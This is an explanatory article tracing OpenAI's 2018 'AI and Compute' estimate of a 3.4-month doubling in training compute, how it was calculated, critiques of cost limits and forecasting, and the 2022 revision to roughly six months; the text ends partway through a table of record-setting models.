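# OpenAI's "AI and Compute" trend and its revisions, 2018 to 2026

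## The 2018 analysis: what OpenAI counted and how it reached 3.4 months

OpenAI researchers Dario Amodei and Danny Hernandez published "AI and Compute" on the company's blog on 16 May 2018. They estimated how much computation went into training 15 AI systems and plotted the estimates by date. They reported that the computation used in the largest training runs had doubled every 3.4 months since 2012, growing more than 300,000-fold. By comparison, the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years, according to Moore's law. Forecasters took up the 3.4-month figure within weeks, and researchers with more data have since revised it to around six months.

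A neural network learns through training, in which software runs examples through the network, measures its errors and adjusts a large set of numbers inside it to reduce those errors. This process consists mostly of additions and multiplications, and the number of these operations needed to train a model is its training compute. Researchers measure it in floating-point operations (FLOP), counting each addition or multiplication as one FLOP. They normally count only the final training run, which produces the finished model. Developers often train a system several times to find good settings, but *Compute Trends Across Three Eras of Machine Learning* (Sevilla, Heim and colleagues, 2022) notes that papers often leave out those trial runs.

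OpenAI gave its estimates in petaflop/s-days. One petaflop/s-day is the number of operations a machine performs in a day (86,400 seconds) at 10^15 operations per second. That is about 8.64 × 10^19 operations, which OpenAI rounds to 10^20. Like a kilowatt-hour, the unit measures a total, but some early coverage treated it as a rate. For example, iTnews wrote in *AI's compute hunger outpaces Moore's law* that AlphaGo Zero, the Go-playing program that Google's DeepMind unveiled in 2017, used around 1,800 petaflop/s "a day". That figure is the total for the program's entire training.

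A quantity that doubles every d months grows by a factor of 2^(12/d) a year. Doubling every 3.4 months therefore means growth of about 11.5 times a year, compared with 4 times for doubling every six months and 1.4 times for every 24 months. Over five years, a 3.4-month doubling time gives roughly 200,000-fold growth, and a six-month one about 1,000-fold.

Amodei and Hernandez used a log-linear fit to get a doubling time from scattered estimates. They plotted the logarithm of each system's compute against its date and drew the straight line closest to the points. Steady exponential growth looks straight on such a chart, and the slope of the line gives the doubling time. A 3.4-month doubling time means that compute grew a little more than tenfold a year. Every point affects the slope, and the points near either end of the period affect it most, so the result depends a good deal on which systems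 are included.

The post compares the growth in training compute with Moore's law, the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years. People often apply the term to computing performance in general, and OpenAI used it in that loose sense, to mean the rate at which compute would have grown if nothing but the chips had changed.

### Why compute per model, and which models

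Amodei and Hernandez attributed progress in AI to better algorithms, more data and more compute. The first two are hard to track, but compute is easier to quantify. OpenAI measured it per model because that was the number "most likely to correlate to how powerful our best models are". The speed of a single chip doesn't reflect how many chips a laboratory uses or for how long. The capacity of the biggest data centre would overstate the compute used by any one model, because limits on parallel computing, in both hardware and algorithms, kept a single model from using all of it effectively.

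Synced's *AI Doubling Its Compute Every 3.5 Months* (2018) collected reactions to the analysis the next day. Jeremy Howard, a founding researcher at the teaching group fast.ai, thought OpenAI had it backwards. He argued that researchers will use whatever hardware they can get, so the chart tracks only the growing supply of hardware. Will Knight of *MIT Technology Review* doubted that capabilities would always advance in step with computing power. Both objections concern what the growth means for progress in AI, not the accuracy of the chart's estimates.

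OpenAI charted fifteen systems that were relatively well known, used a lot of compute for their time, and had enough published detail for an estimate. They run from AlexNet, the image classifier whose win in the 2012 ImageNet contest set off the wave of interest in neural networks, to AlphaGo Zero and its successor AlphaZero in late 2017. About half of the systems in between recognise images, and the rest translate, transcribe speech or play games.

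### The two methods, with AlexNet as the example

Few of the developers had published a compute total, so Amodei and Hernandez had to work most of them out. Their preferred method was to count operations in the model itself. For AlexNet it goes like this:

1. Passing one image through the network (the forward pass) takes about 0.75 billion multiply-adds, each of them a multiplication followed by an addition.
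2. A multiply-add counts as two operations, which makes 1.5 billion FLOP.
3. Learning from the image also requires a backward pass, which works out how each adjustable number contributed to the error. Multiplying by three covers both passes and gives 4.5 billion FLOP per image.
4. The training set held 1.2 million images and AlexNet went through it 90 times, so the network processed 108 million images in all.

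The product is a little under 5 × 10^17 FLOP. OpenAI gives 4.7 × 10^17, or 0.0054 petaflop/s-days, slightly less than its rounded inputs yield. The factor of three in the third step is an approximation. *Estimating training compute of deep learning models*, a guide from Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks trends in AI, explains that the backward pass computes two sets of gradients for each layer, one for the layer's own weights and one to pass back to the previous layer. Each set takes about as much computation as the forward pass, so the two passes together take about three times as much as the forward pass alone.

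The other method estimates compute from the hardware and the training time, so it doesn't require knowing the network's design. AlexNet's developers reported that training took "between five and six days" on two GTX 580 graphics cards (GPUs), each with a theoretical peak of 1.58 × 10^12 operations per second. Running at that peak for 5.5 days, the two cards would have delivered about 0.017 petaflop/s-days. Real training runs fall short of the peak because processors sit idle while they wait for data from memory or from each other, and because some of the work doesn't split evenly across a chip. Amodei and Hernandez assumed from experience that GPUs manage 33% of their peak and ordinary processors 17%, unless they had better information about a particular system. A third of 0.017 is close to the published result of 0.0058 petaflop/s-days.

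For AlexNet, then, the two methods differ by about 7%. The agreement is not always so good, as the other sums that OpenAI published make clear (all figures in petaflop/s-days):

| System | Task | Counting operations | GPU time |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | image recognition | 0.0054 | 0.0058 |
| Dropout | image recognition | – | 0.0021 |
| Visualizing and Understanding Conv Nets | image recognition | – | 0.0062 |
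| DQN | Atari video games | 0.000027 | – |
| Seq2Seq | translation | 0.085 | 0.093 |
| VGG | image recognition | 0.098 | 0.12 |
| DeepSpeech2 | speech recognition | 0.30 | 0.25 |
| ResNet | image recognition | 0.117 | – |
| Xception | image recognition | – | 5.0 |
| Neural Architecture Search | designing image-recognition networks | 22 | 31 |
| Neural Machine Translation | translation | – | 79 |

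OpenAI aimed for estimates within a factor of 2 to 3 of the true value and checked most of them with the systems' developers. Where both methods were available, their results differed by at most a factor of 1.5 in these examples. Epoch AI later ran the same comparison on a few models and found differences of at most a factor of 1.7. Epoch AI still uses both methods, according to *Estimation*, the documentation for its current database. It prefers counting where the details allow it and puts typical utilization in large runs at 30 to 50%.

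Two entries are less reliable than the stated accuracy suggests. For Google's 2016 Neural Machine Translation system, Amodei and Hernandez started from the published experiment, which used about 2.5 petaflop/s-days, and multiplied by roughly 32 to allow for the production version's much larger data set. Most of OpenAI's figure of 79 petaflop/s-days is therefore a guess about a run that Google had not publicly described in full. For Neural Architecture Search, software proposed and trained 12,800 small networks to find one good design, and OpenAI counted all of them. Each network took about 0.0017 petaflop/s-days, less than AlexNet. Whether 12,800 small runs count as one large run is a matter of definition, and if OpenAI had counted only the final run, the figure would be several powers of ten lower.

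### Checking the headline

The 300,000-fold figure compares AlexNet with AlphaGo Zero. *Interpreting AI compute trends* (Carey, 2018) puts AlphaGo Zero at 1,860 petaflop/s-days, which is about 320,000 times AlexNet's 0.0058, or a little over 18 doublings. The 61 months between AlexNet in September 2012 and AlphaGo Zero in October 2017 give an average doubling time of 3.3 months. This calculation uses only two points, but the fit through all 15 gave almost the same result.

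Errors in the individual estimates have little effect on the doubling time. If both endpoints were wrong by a factor of 3 in opposite directions, it would still fall between 2.8 and 4.0 months, because each error amounts to only about one and a half doublings out of 18. Choosing a different endpoint can change the result by a similar amount. AlphaZero appeared two months after AlphaGo Zero, and *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks* (Hernandez and Brown, 2020) cites OpenAI's estimate that AlphaZero used 4.4 times less compute. From AlexNet to AlphaZero, compute grew about 73,000-fold, with a doubling time of 3.9 months.

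The post originally gave slightly different numbers. *Trend in compute used in training for headline AI results*, published by the forecasting research group AI Impacts on 17 May 2018, quotes the first version, which had a doubling time of 3.5 months and an 18-month Moore's law that would have yielded only 12-fold growth. Synced and iTnews repeated the 3.5-month and 18-month figures, and Carey still used 3.5 months that July. OpenAI's corrected text gives 3.4 months, a two-year Moore's law and 7-fold growth, and the sentence has a footnote marker named "correction" in OpenAI's feed. The 2019 addendum on OpenAI's site, which extends the chart back to 1959, also uses 3.4 months and about two years.

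The shift from 3.5 to 3.4 looks like a matter of rounding. According to AI Impacts, the caption under the original chart already put the line of best fit at 3.43 months. The new figure for Moore's law made more difference, since it nearly halved the growth that better chips alone would have brought. (Over exactly 61 months the two versions of the law give about 10-fold and 6-fold growth, so OpenAI seems to have counted a few months past AlphaGo Zero.)

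It is less clear what the 15 points are a sample of. The headline claim is about "the largest AI training runs", yet the chart includes DQN, DeepMind's Atari-playing network of 2013, which used 0.000027 petaflop/s-days, about 1/200 of what AlexNet had used the year before. Dave Gershgorn, then a reporter at Quartz, told Synced that the most interesting part of the chart was how much of an outlier DQN remained. A very low point early in the period lowers the left end of the line and makes the slope steeper, though one point among 15 has a limited effect.

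The selection also left out important results that had needed only modest compute. OpenAI lists these in an appendix and describes them as immaterial to the quantitative analysis. One is *Attention Is All You Need*, the June 2017 paper that introduced the transformer, the network design behind later language models. OpenAI puts its compute at 0.089 petaflop/s-days, about 20,000 times less than AlphaGo Zero used a few months later. The transformer didn't meet the rule that a result must have used a lot of compute for its time, but neither did DQN, which OpenAI included in the chart. The set is best understood as a collection of famous results, most of which used a lot of compute. Its trend line measures something between the growth of record compute and the growth of compute in well-known work generally.

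### Where the growth came from

Amodei and Hernandez divided the history into four periods. Before 2012, researchers seldom used GPUs for machine learning, which made results like those in the chart difficult to achieve. From 2012 to 2014, most results used one to eight GPUs and took 0.001 to 0.1 petaflop/s-days. From 2014 to 2016, large results used 10 to 100 GPUs, each several times faster than before, and took 0.1 to 10 petaflop/s-days. Adding more chips at that stage brought diminishing returns because the standard technique of splitting the training data among them became less effective.

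In 2016 and 2017 that limit rose, at least for some applications. Researchers learned to train on very large batches of examples and to search over thousands of network designs in parallel. They also learned to use expert iteration, as in AlphaGo Zero, where a program learns from the moves its own search finds. Google's TPUs, chips designed for neural networks, and faster connections between chips also helped.

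Custom hardware contributed throughout, but OpenAI gives most of the credit to researchers who kept finding ways to use more chips in parallel and were willing to pay for them. Synced wrongly attributed the increase largely to hardware development. That cannot be right, because if Moore's law accounts for a factor of 7 in the 300,000-fold growth, something else must account for a factor of more than 40,000. Hernandez and Brown later split the trend in the same way, separating Moore's law from spending and parallelism, and noted that the second part is hard to divide further. The size of a run is limited both by how many chips a team can afford and by the scientific problem of how many it can usefully apply to one model.

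Spending can rise much faster than chips improve, but not indefinitely, which matters for the forecast. In 2018 OpenAI believed that the largest training runs used hardware with a purchase price in the single-digit millions of dollars. It saw several reasons for further growth. Start-ups were promising more efficient AI chips within a year or two, and some of the new forms of parallelism could in principle be combined so that their gains multiplied. Companies already used most of their neural-network computing to run finished models for users, so they owned, or could afford, many more chips than they were using for training. OpenAI expected cost to eventually limit the number of chips and physics to limit their efficiency, but it thought the absolute limits were still far away because the world was spending about $1 trillion a year on hardware.

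Amodei and Hernandez concluded that it would be "a mistake to be confident this trend won't continue in the short term". They thought it could go on for "several more years" given enough economic incentive. Three more years at 3.4 months per doubling would have meant another 1,500-fold increase. They warned against certainty that the growth would stop without predicting that it would continue, and added that past trends alone could not show how long it would last. They gave no end date and no level of compute that a future model should reach.

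## From the first forecasts to the apparent stall, 2018 to early 2022

Amodei and Hernandez had declined to say how long the growth would last. Six weeks later, on 26 June 2018, Greg Brockman, OpenAI's co-founder and chief technology officer, told a US House hearing that OpenAI expected the trend to continue "for the next five years using only today's proven hardware technologies", without breakthroughs such as quantum computing. According to the transcript, the House Committee on Science, Space, and Technology's *Artificial Intelligence* (2018), he compared the growth since 2012 to increasing a phone battery's life from one day to 800 years, and said five more years would increase it to 100 million years. His arithmetic is right, since five years at 3.5 months per doubling is about 17 doublings, or growth of about 145,000 times.

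Brockman was more careful in his written statement, *Testimony of Mr. Greg Brockman*. He expected the trend to continue but gave no date. His five-year forecast was only that compute would see "substantial increases" each year, which growth far slower than a 3.4-month doubling would satisfy. His main evidence was that OpenAI was tracking more than 45 start-ups building AI chips, most of them with proven technology. He also said this "tsunami of compute" might be enough to produce artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning systems that outperform people at most economically valuable work. He told the hearing that OpenAI did not know whether it would, but could not confidently rule it out.

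### Carey's cost ceiling

Ryan Carey, a researcher at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, thought five years a bold prediction. In July 2018 Carey worked out how long anyone could afford the trend. Compute was growing about tenfold a year, but its price had fallen tenfold only every 4 years over the long run, and more recently only every 12. Cheaper chips therefore offset little of the growth, and Carey calculated that the cost of the largest run was rising tenfold every 1.1 to 1.4 years. (He made a small slip, treating the 0.97 years that a tenfold rise takes as the number of tenfold rises in a year. The correct range is about 1.05 to 1.3 years, which brings his deadlines forward by 7 or 8%.)

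Carey started from AlphaGo Zero, which he estimated had cost roughly $10 million, including preliminary experiments. DeepMind's head, Demis Hassabis, had said that the hardware cost as much as $35 million, but other projects used it too. Renting the same chips from Google's cloud would also have cost about $35 million, and Carey assumed that Google's own costs were a tenth of its prices.

He then set two ceilings:

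- **A company could spend $20 billion**, about the annual research budget of Amazon or Google. That is 2,000 times the starting cost, and the trend would get there in 3.7 to 4.6 years.
- **The US government could spend $200 billion**, or 1% of GDP, roughly the share that the Manhattan Project had taken. That is 20,000 times the starting cost, and the trend would get there in 4.9 to 6 years.

Brockman's five years was therefore longer than companies could afford to continue the trend, but about a year shorter than a government could. Carey published a wider range, 3.5 to 10 years, because he allowed for specialised chips making compute another 1,000 times cheaper, which would add three or four years. He didn't predict that they would. Without that price drop, his range is 3.5 to 6 years, and even that is an upper bound, since companies might lose interest long before they ran out of money.

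Carey thought another 3.5 years of the trend might still provide enough compute to match an adult human's abilities, if AI developers had a learning algorithm as efficient as the brain's. The largest training run would by then use about 13 million petaflop/s-days. By the median of the estimates he used, simulating a human brain for 18 years would take 7 million. But the estimates ranged from 200 petaflop/s-days, which AlphaGo Zero had already exceeded, to 7 × 10^13, which the trend could not reach before training runs became unaffordable.

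### Two readings of the same growth

OpenAI presented its trend as a reason to prepare for "systems far outside today's capabilities". It argued that compute had been a key component of progress and was growing much faster than people had realised, so systems might soon become much more capable.

Carey's colleague Ben Garfinkel, in *Reinterpreting “AI and Compute”* (2018), argued that the same numbers could just as easily support the opposite conclusion. People already had a view of how far AI had come since 2012, and learning that the largest runs had grown 300,000-fold changed only how much compute they thought that progress had taken. If they had underestimated the growth in compute, they had overestimated what each increase achieved. They had also overestimated how long the growth could last, because spending that rises tenfold a year soon meets a limit. The more progress depends on compute,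 the more it should slow when the growth in compute does, and the field will have got less far by then than people expected.

Garfinkel considered this the default reading. In other fields, observers usually treat a rapid rise in research spending as a bad sign. Drug companies, for instance, worry that exponentially growing budgets have produced only steady progress. Anyone who treats AI differently should have a clear reason.

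The best reason Garfinkel could find for thinking that faster compute growth would bring forward the date when AI matches the brain was a threshold argument like the one Carey had explored. It assumes that we can estimate the compute needed to match the brain without relying on AI's record so far, that the trend will reach this level before it stalls, and that having enough compute is nearly sufficient. Faster growth would then bring the date closer, perhaps from ten years away to five. Garfinkel doubted that anyone could make a convincing case for all three assumptions. Carey's estimates of the compute needed to match the brain span more than eleven orders of magnitude, which supports Garfinkel's doubt about the first.

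*On AI and Compute*, a reply posted in March 2019, treats capability as the product of compute and algorithms. It agrees that people should lower their opinion of current algorithms, but not that they should expect slower progress overall, because nobody can measure capability precisely and it might be higher than it looked. In the comments, someone who forecast AI by extrapolating visible progress accepted that people who did this without knowing about the growth in compute should move their predicted dates later. Forecasters who compare compute with the brain have reason to move theirs earlier. OpenAI's data cannot settle which method is better, so Garfinkel was right that the trend alone is weak evidence for AGI arriving soon.

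### The 2019 addendum

In November 2019 Girish Sastry and colleagues at OpenAI extended the chart back to 1959. They added about ten systems, beginning with the perceptron, an early and very simple neural network. The others included NETtalk, which learned to pronounce English text, the backgammon program TD-Gammon, and networks that read handwritten digits. Where they could, they rebuilt the old models and counted the operations. Many of the original papers omitted hardware details, so these estimates are rougher than the 2018 ones and are meant to give only the right order of magnitude. Compute in these older results doubled about every two years, in line with Moore's law, until the 3.4-month trend began in about 2012.

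The two-year doubling time is more reliable than ten rough data points might suggest, because the 53 years from 1959 to 2012 contain about 26 such doublings. Even if the estimates at both ends were wrong by a factor of ten in opposite directions, the doubling time would still be between 1.6 and 2.7 years, far longer than 3.4 months. The date of the break is less certain because it falls exactly where the older data meet the 2018 data, and there are so few early systems that the change could have come some years earlier.

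Sastry and colleagues also saw little sign of the "AI winters", periods when funding and enthusiasm for AI collapsed. This is their weakest finding. The chart has no system between the perceptron and NETtalk, which dates from the second half of the 1980s, so it contains no data for the winter of the 1970s. As a footnote in OpenAI's text acknowledges, the analysis also excludes expert systems, programs built from hand-written rules. These attracted substantial investment in those decades, but a boom and bust in them would not appear on a chart of training compute.

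The addendum ends by suggesting that policymakers consider giving academic researchers more money, because some kinds of AI research were becoming too expensive for universities.

Sastry and colleagues extended the chart back by half a century but added no newer data points. *MIT Technology Review*'s *The computing power needed to train AI is now rising seven times faster than ever before* (2019) noted that the chart was missing the language models BERT and GPT-2, as well as AlphaStar, DeepMind's program for the video game StarCraft II. OpenAI described the chart's modern era as running "from 2012 to now", but the newest data point was almost two years old, so nobody could tell from the chart whether the trend was continuing.

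### Getting more from each operation

Raw compute also leaves out improvements in how efficiently researchers use it. In 2020 Hernandez and Brown trained newer image-recognition networks until each matched AlexNet's accuracy, and counted the operations. The best network of 2019 needed 44 times less compute than AlexNet, so the requirement had halved about every 16 months. OpenAI's summary of the work, *AI and Efficiency*, gives an example of faster improvement in translation, where the 2017 transformer outperformed a 2014 system while using 61 times less training compute.

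The growth in raw compute therefore understates the growth in what that compute can achieve. Hernandez and Brown multiplied the 300,000-fold increase by a 25-fold gain in efficiency up to 2018 and estimated that the "effective" compute of the largest runs had risen 7.5 million times. They called this estimate speculative, since it applies a rate measured on image recognition to game-playing and language systems. The 44-fold figure is also somewhat uncertain, because AlexNet had almost reached its final accuracy after 62 of its 90 passes through the data. If its developers had stopped there, the measured gain would have been 30-fold.

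### The stall

In spring 2021, Alex Lyzhov added newer systems to OpenAI's chart in *“AI and Compute” trend isn’t predictive of what is happening*, estimating the compute of most of them by OpenAI's hardware method. The largest training run he found, for OpenAI's 2020 language model GPT-3, had used less than twice as much compute as AlphaGo Zero. The record had therefore less than doubled between 2018 and 2021, after doubling about ten times in the previous three years. Lyzhov estimated that a new model would need about 100 times GPT-3's compute to be on the trend line and would cost $200 million to $1.5 billion to train. GPT-3 might have cost $5 million to $12 million.

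A forum user had earlier calculated that AlphaStar took 2.4 × 10^24 FLOP, which would have kept the trend roughly on course into 2019. This assumed that DeepMind had trained 600 agents for 14 days each. Lyzhov instead took DeepMind's 14 days to be the length of the whole training process, and used figures from its later paper to get 2 × 10^23 FLOP. Another commenter then pointed out that he had confused chips with the boards that carry them, and corrected the figure to 6 × 10^22. That is one-fortieth of the first estimate and less than half of what AlphaGo Zero used.

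Lyzhov's factor of 100 depends on where one draws the line. A doubling time fixes only the slope, and a line with that slope can pass through the record-holders or through the middle of the points. Andrew Lohn and Micah Musser (2022), of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), used a low line, which stood at 20,000 petaflop/s-days when GPT-3 came out. GPT-3 used about 3,640. Lines with the same 3.4-month doubling drawn through individual systems give very different answers:

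| Where the line passes | Trend in May 2020 (petaflop/s-days) | GPT-3's shortfall in May 2020 | Shortfall by April 2021 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo Zero, October 2017 | 1,000,000 | 280 times | 2,700 times |
| AlexNet, September 2012 | 810,000 | 220 times | 2,100 times |
| AlphaZero, December 2017 | 160,000 | 43 times | 400 times |
| Lohn and Musser's line | 20,000 | 5.5 times | 50 times |

Lohn and Musser's line, traced back to October 2017, gives only about 36 petaflop/s-days, a fiftieth of what AlphaGo Zero used. Because their line was so low, they could write that the 3.4-month doubling had continued "more or less uninterrupted from AlexNet to GPT-3", although the average doubling time between those two models was 4.8 months.

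GPT-3 falls short on every line, so growth had clearly slowed. Whether it had stalled depends on AlphaGo Zero. Lyzhov used that system as the end point of his ten fast doublings and as the baseline for the next three years, so an unusually large training run there would exaggerate both the earlier growth and the later stall. From AlphaZero to GPT-3, compute grew almost ninefold in 29 months, doubling about every nine months. Sevilla and colleagues examined the AlphaGo systems' influence in their 2022 revision. Epoch AI's *Training compute of frontier AI models* later excluded AlphaGo Zero and its predecessor AlphaGo Master and still found that growth slowed, most likely around 2018, to about 4.2 times a year.

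One of Lyzhov's commenters relayed the writer Gwern Branwen's view that disruptions to chip supply and demand were partly responsible, in which case the slowdown might be temporary. Another thought that companies would need a profitable use for bigger models before they paid for them.

### Extrapolating to the limit

In January 2022 Lohn and Musser repeated Carey's exercise with newer prices. At full speed, a Google TPU took about 57 hours and $450 in rental fees to perform one petaflop/s-day. GPT-3 would have cost about $1.65 million at that rate, though they thought $4.6 million more realistic because chips never run at full speed. They kept the lower price so as not to exaggerate the problem. By the end of 2021 their trend line called for a model of just over a million petaflop/s-days, at a cost of more than $450 million. If the price of compute stayed the same, the largest run would overtake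 some famous projects:

| Cost of the largest run on the trend line | Date |
|---|---|
| National Ignition Facility, a US fusion laboratory ($3.5 billion) | October 2022 |
| The search for the Higgs boson ($13.25 billion) | May 2023 |
| A year of the Apollo programme, as a share of today's GDP (about $450 billion) | October 2024 |
| US GDP | June 2026 |

The cost of following the trend would reach US GDP in November 2026 if the amount of compute a dollar buys doubled every four years. If it doubled every two years, that point would come only six months later, in May 2027.

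The supply of chips set a similar limit. Lohn and Musser estimated from Nvidia's sales that 35 million AI chips a year were going into data centres, which was probably an overestimate. By December 2025, a single model on the trend line would need every one of those chips for three years, which is about as long as a chip lasts. Even a tenfold error in the number of chips would move that date by only a year.

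They saw a third obstacle in coordinating so many chips. The largest models no longer fitted on one processor. Developers split each copy of Megatron-Turing NLG, a language model announced in October 2021, across 280 GPUs and ran eight copies at once on different parts of the data. The processors must constantly exchange results, which can slow the whole training run at large scale.

Lohn and Musser concluded that the trend would break within two to three years at the latest, and might have broken already. Their calculations are convincing for the 3.4-month doubling time but have little bearing on slower growth. At the same $450 per petaflop/s-day, training runs that started at GPT-3's size and doubled in compute every six months would not cost as much as US GDP until about 2032. They expected compute to keep growing, but more slowly, with better algorithms and more specialised applications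 supplying more of the progress. They advised the US government to focus on training and attracting researchers instead of simply trying to outspend its rivals on compute.

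## The 2022 revision: about six months instead of 3.4

In February 2022, a month after Lohn and Musser's report, Sevilla and colleagues published training compute estimates for 123 systems dating back to 1952, about eight times as many systems as OpenAI charted in 2018. The estimates showed training compute doubling roughly every six months since 2010. Lennart Heim, one of the six authors, later summarised the paper and said compute had grown by a factor of 55 million over 12 years. If compute had doubled every 3.4 months for that long, it would have grown by a factor of more than 5 trillion.

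Heim had reported the slower rate a few months before the paper appeared. In *Transformative AI and Compute* (2021), he used 57 models and found a doubling time of 18 months before 2012 and 6.2 months after. For the period OpenAI had covered, from AlexNet to AlphaZero, he found 3.6 months. Heim did not try to explain the change and warned that the dataset was incomplete. Commenting as lennart, he added that the 6.2-month figure excluded one or two models that used unusually little compute, and that including them raised it to about 7. He also had trouble telling which of his models would have met OpenAI's criteria.

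### The data and the fits

To enter the 2022 dataset, a system needed a learning component, experimental results and some advance on the state of the art. It also had to be notable, which meant more than 1,000 citations, historical importance, an important gain in performance, or use in a notable setting. Citations take years to accumulate, so Sevilla and colleagues relied on their own judgement for systems from 2020 onwards.

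OpenAI had required systems to use a lot of compute for their time. Sevilla and colleagues had no such requirement, so they included the original transformer, which OpenAI had left off its chart because it took so little compute to train. They still removed five systems with extremely low compute, mostly from unusual fields such as poker and the card game Hanabi.

Sevilla and colleagues used OpenAI's two methods to make their estimates. Many papers omit details that these methods need. Sevilla and colleagues often assumed that GPUs ran at 10% of their peak speed, where OpenAI had assumed 33%, and they sometimes had to guess the type of GPU from the year of publication. An error that affects every year equally moves the trend line up or down without changing its slope, so the estimated doubling time can still be accurate despite a good deal of this guesswork.

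They found each doubling time with a log-linear fit and measured its uncertainty by bootstrapping, drawing 1,000 random samples from the data, with repeats allowed, and fitting a new line to each. They also multiplied each compute estimate by a random factor between a half and two to allow for errors. The middle 95% of the resulting doubling times form the 95% interval.

| Period | Models | Doubling time (months) | 95% interval |
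|---|---|---|---|
| 1952 to 2010 | All (19) | 21.3 | 17.0 to 29.3 |
| 2010 to 2022 | Regular-scale (72) | 5.7 | 4.3 to 9.0 |
| Late 2015 to 2022 | Large-scale (16) | 9.9 | 7.7 to 17.1 |

The middle row seems to contain a mistake. The paper ends its fitted line at 2 × 10^18 FLOP, but compute doubling every 5.7 months would reach that level in under six years, not twelve. A more detailed table in the same paper ends the line at 2 × 10^22 FLOP and gives a doubling time of 5.6 months, with an interval of 5.1 to 6.2. Those figures fit the full twelve years and are probably the ones to use.

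The result for the years before 2010 agrees with the two-year doubling in OpenAI's 2019 addendum. Sevilla and colleagues dated the shift to faster growth to 2010, two years before AlexNet, because researchers were already training large networks on GPUs by then and some of those networks had beaten older methods. Starting from 2012 instead barely changes the doubling time for all models, from 5.6 months to 5.7.

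### The same years with twice the data

Sevilla and colleagues also ran their fit on OpenAI's own period, from AlexNet in September 2012 to AlphaZero in December 2017. With 31 models instead of 15, they got a doubling time of 3.7 months, with an interval of 2.8 to 6.2 months. OpenAI's 3.4 months is well inside that range, so the 2018 figure was a fair description of those five years, and the small sample did not distort it much.

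The answer changed when the period grew longer:

| Models | September 2012 to December 2017 | December 2017 to February 2022 | September 2012 to February 2022 |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 3.7 (2.8 to 6.2) | 4.5 (3.3 to 7.1) | 5.7 (4.9 to 6.8) |
| Regular-scale | 4.5 (3.2 to 7.8) | 4.2 (3.1 to 6.0) | 5.7 (5.0 to 6.8) |
| Large-scale (from September 2015) | 3.0 (2.1 to 3.5) | 8.7 (5.4 to 14.6) | 10.7 (7.8 to 27.2) |

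(Doubling times in months, with 95% intervals in brackets.)

In every row, the doubling time for the whole period is longer than for either part because the lines fitted to the two parts don't meet. For all models, the line for the earlier years reaches 10^21 FLOP in December 2017, and the line for the later years starts that same month at 5 × 10^19, twenty times lower. This drop makes a single line through both periods flatter. Most of the apparent slowdown comes from the drop around the end of 2017, after which compute in the typical notable model grew nearly as fast as before.

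The interval for the doubling time in OpenAI's period extends to 6.2 months, so it includes the 5.7 months that Sevilla and colleagues found for the full period. Models released in the same year differ in compute by several powers of ten, so five years of data cannot reliably separate a doubling time of 3.4 months from one of 5.7. Amodei and Hernandez published no interval with their 3.4-month figure. If they had, forecasters might have been slower to extrapolate the trend.

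When they announced the paper, the authors suggested doubling the timelines of any analysis that had relied on the 3.4-month figure. This is about right for Carey's cost ceiling. If compute doubled every 5.7 months and prices fell as Carey assumed, the cost of the largest run would rise tenfold every 1.8 to 2.6 years, instead of every 1.05 to 1.3 years.

### One trend that slowed, or two trends

Sevilla and colleagues offered two explanations for the difference from OpenAI's estimate. Training compute may have followed a single trend, doubling about every four months until the end of 2017 and about every five months afterwards. Or a separate group of very large models may have split off in late 2015, beginning with DeepMind's early versions of AlphaGo. In that case OpenAI had fitted one line to two trends, and the line was steeper than either because it started among ordinary models and ended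 among exceptionally large ones.

*Compute Trends Across Three Eras of Machine Learning* prefers the explanation with two trends, for two reasons. Two trends fit developments after 2017 better than a single trend, which had failed to continue, as Lyzhov showed in *“AI and Compute” trend isn’t predictive of what is happening*. The paper also suggests that companies had suddenly become willing to pay far more for a few flagship projects. As rough evidence, it cites costs of $35 million for AlphaGo Zero, $12 million for AlphaStar and $4.6 million for GPT-3.

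Neither reason is strong. The authors divided the models after seeing the data up to 2022, so a good fit after 2017 is not a successful prediction. The cost figures fall over time, and the highest of them matches the cloud rental price, which Carey had assumed was ten times Google's own cost.

The method of picking the large-scale models is also open to doubt. Sevilla and colleagues first chose them by eye and then looked for a statistical rule that would select the same ones. They calculated how many standard deviations each model's compute, on a logarithmic scale, lay above the average for models published around the same time. They set the threshold at 0.76, which selected 20 of the 83 models from 2016 onwards, or 24%. But about 22% of models would lie above that threshold in a single normal distribution, so a separate group isn't needed to explain the result.

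The authors acknowledged that the boundary was debatable and listed 13 systems that could go on either side, including OpenAI Five, which played the video game Dota 2, and the image generator DALL-E. They tried two lower thresholds, which raised the number of large-scale models to 26 and then 32. The doubling time for large-scale models rose from 10.3 months to 10.7 and 11.6, and the one for regular-scale models rose from 6.0 months to at most 6.7. The results therefore don't depend on the exact boundary, but this is weak evidence for two groups, because one can split a single broad spread of models at any threshold and fit a line to each part.

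Two trends with these slopes could not both have lasted. On the fitted trends, large-scale models used over 1,000 times as much compute as regular ones in 2016, but only about 30 times as much by early 2022. If both trends had continued, regular models would have caught up around 2027, which is impossible because the large-scale models are by definition the biggest. Sevilla and colleagues allowed that the slower growth of the large-scale group might be noise, and wrote in their conclusion that they were "not confident in the distinction".

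Separating the groups accounts for part of the difference from OpenAI's result. Within OpenAI's period, it lengthens the doubling time from 3.7 months to 4.5 and reduces the drop at the end of 2017 from twentyfold to fivefold. The paper says that either the separation or the longer period would be enough to explain the discrepancy. Its figures support this better for the longer period, which gives a doubling time of 5.7 months with or without the large-scale models.

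### The AlphaGo systems

A reader who went through the authors' spreadsheet suggested a simpler explanation, that DeepMind had used far more compute on Go than anyone was using on anything else. AlphaGo Master, from January 2017, used 22 times as much compute as any system before it. AlphaGo Zero doubled that in October and kept the record until August 2021. These runs made growth look faster in OpenAI's chart because they came near its end, and slower in the large-scale era because they came near its start.

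Sevilla replied that he was sympathetic to the idea that both systems were off-trend. Including them left the typical slope about the same, he wrote, but made it much less certain. He pointed to the paper's separate analysis of record-setting models, meaning those that used more compute than every earlier one:

| Record-setting models | Doubling time (months) | 95% interval | Variation explained by the line |
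|---|---|---|---|
| 2009 to 2016 (7 models) | 7.2 | 3.1 to 11.9 | 81% |
| 2016 to 2022, with AlphaGo Master and Zero (7 models) | 8.5 | 2.3 to 19.3 | 66% |
| 2016 to 2022, without them (9 models) | 7.5 | from 6.1 | 93% |

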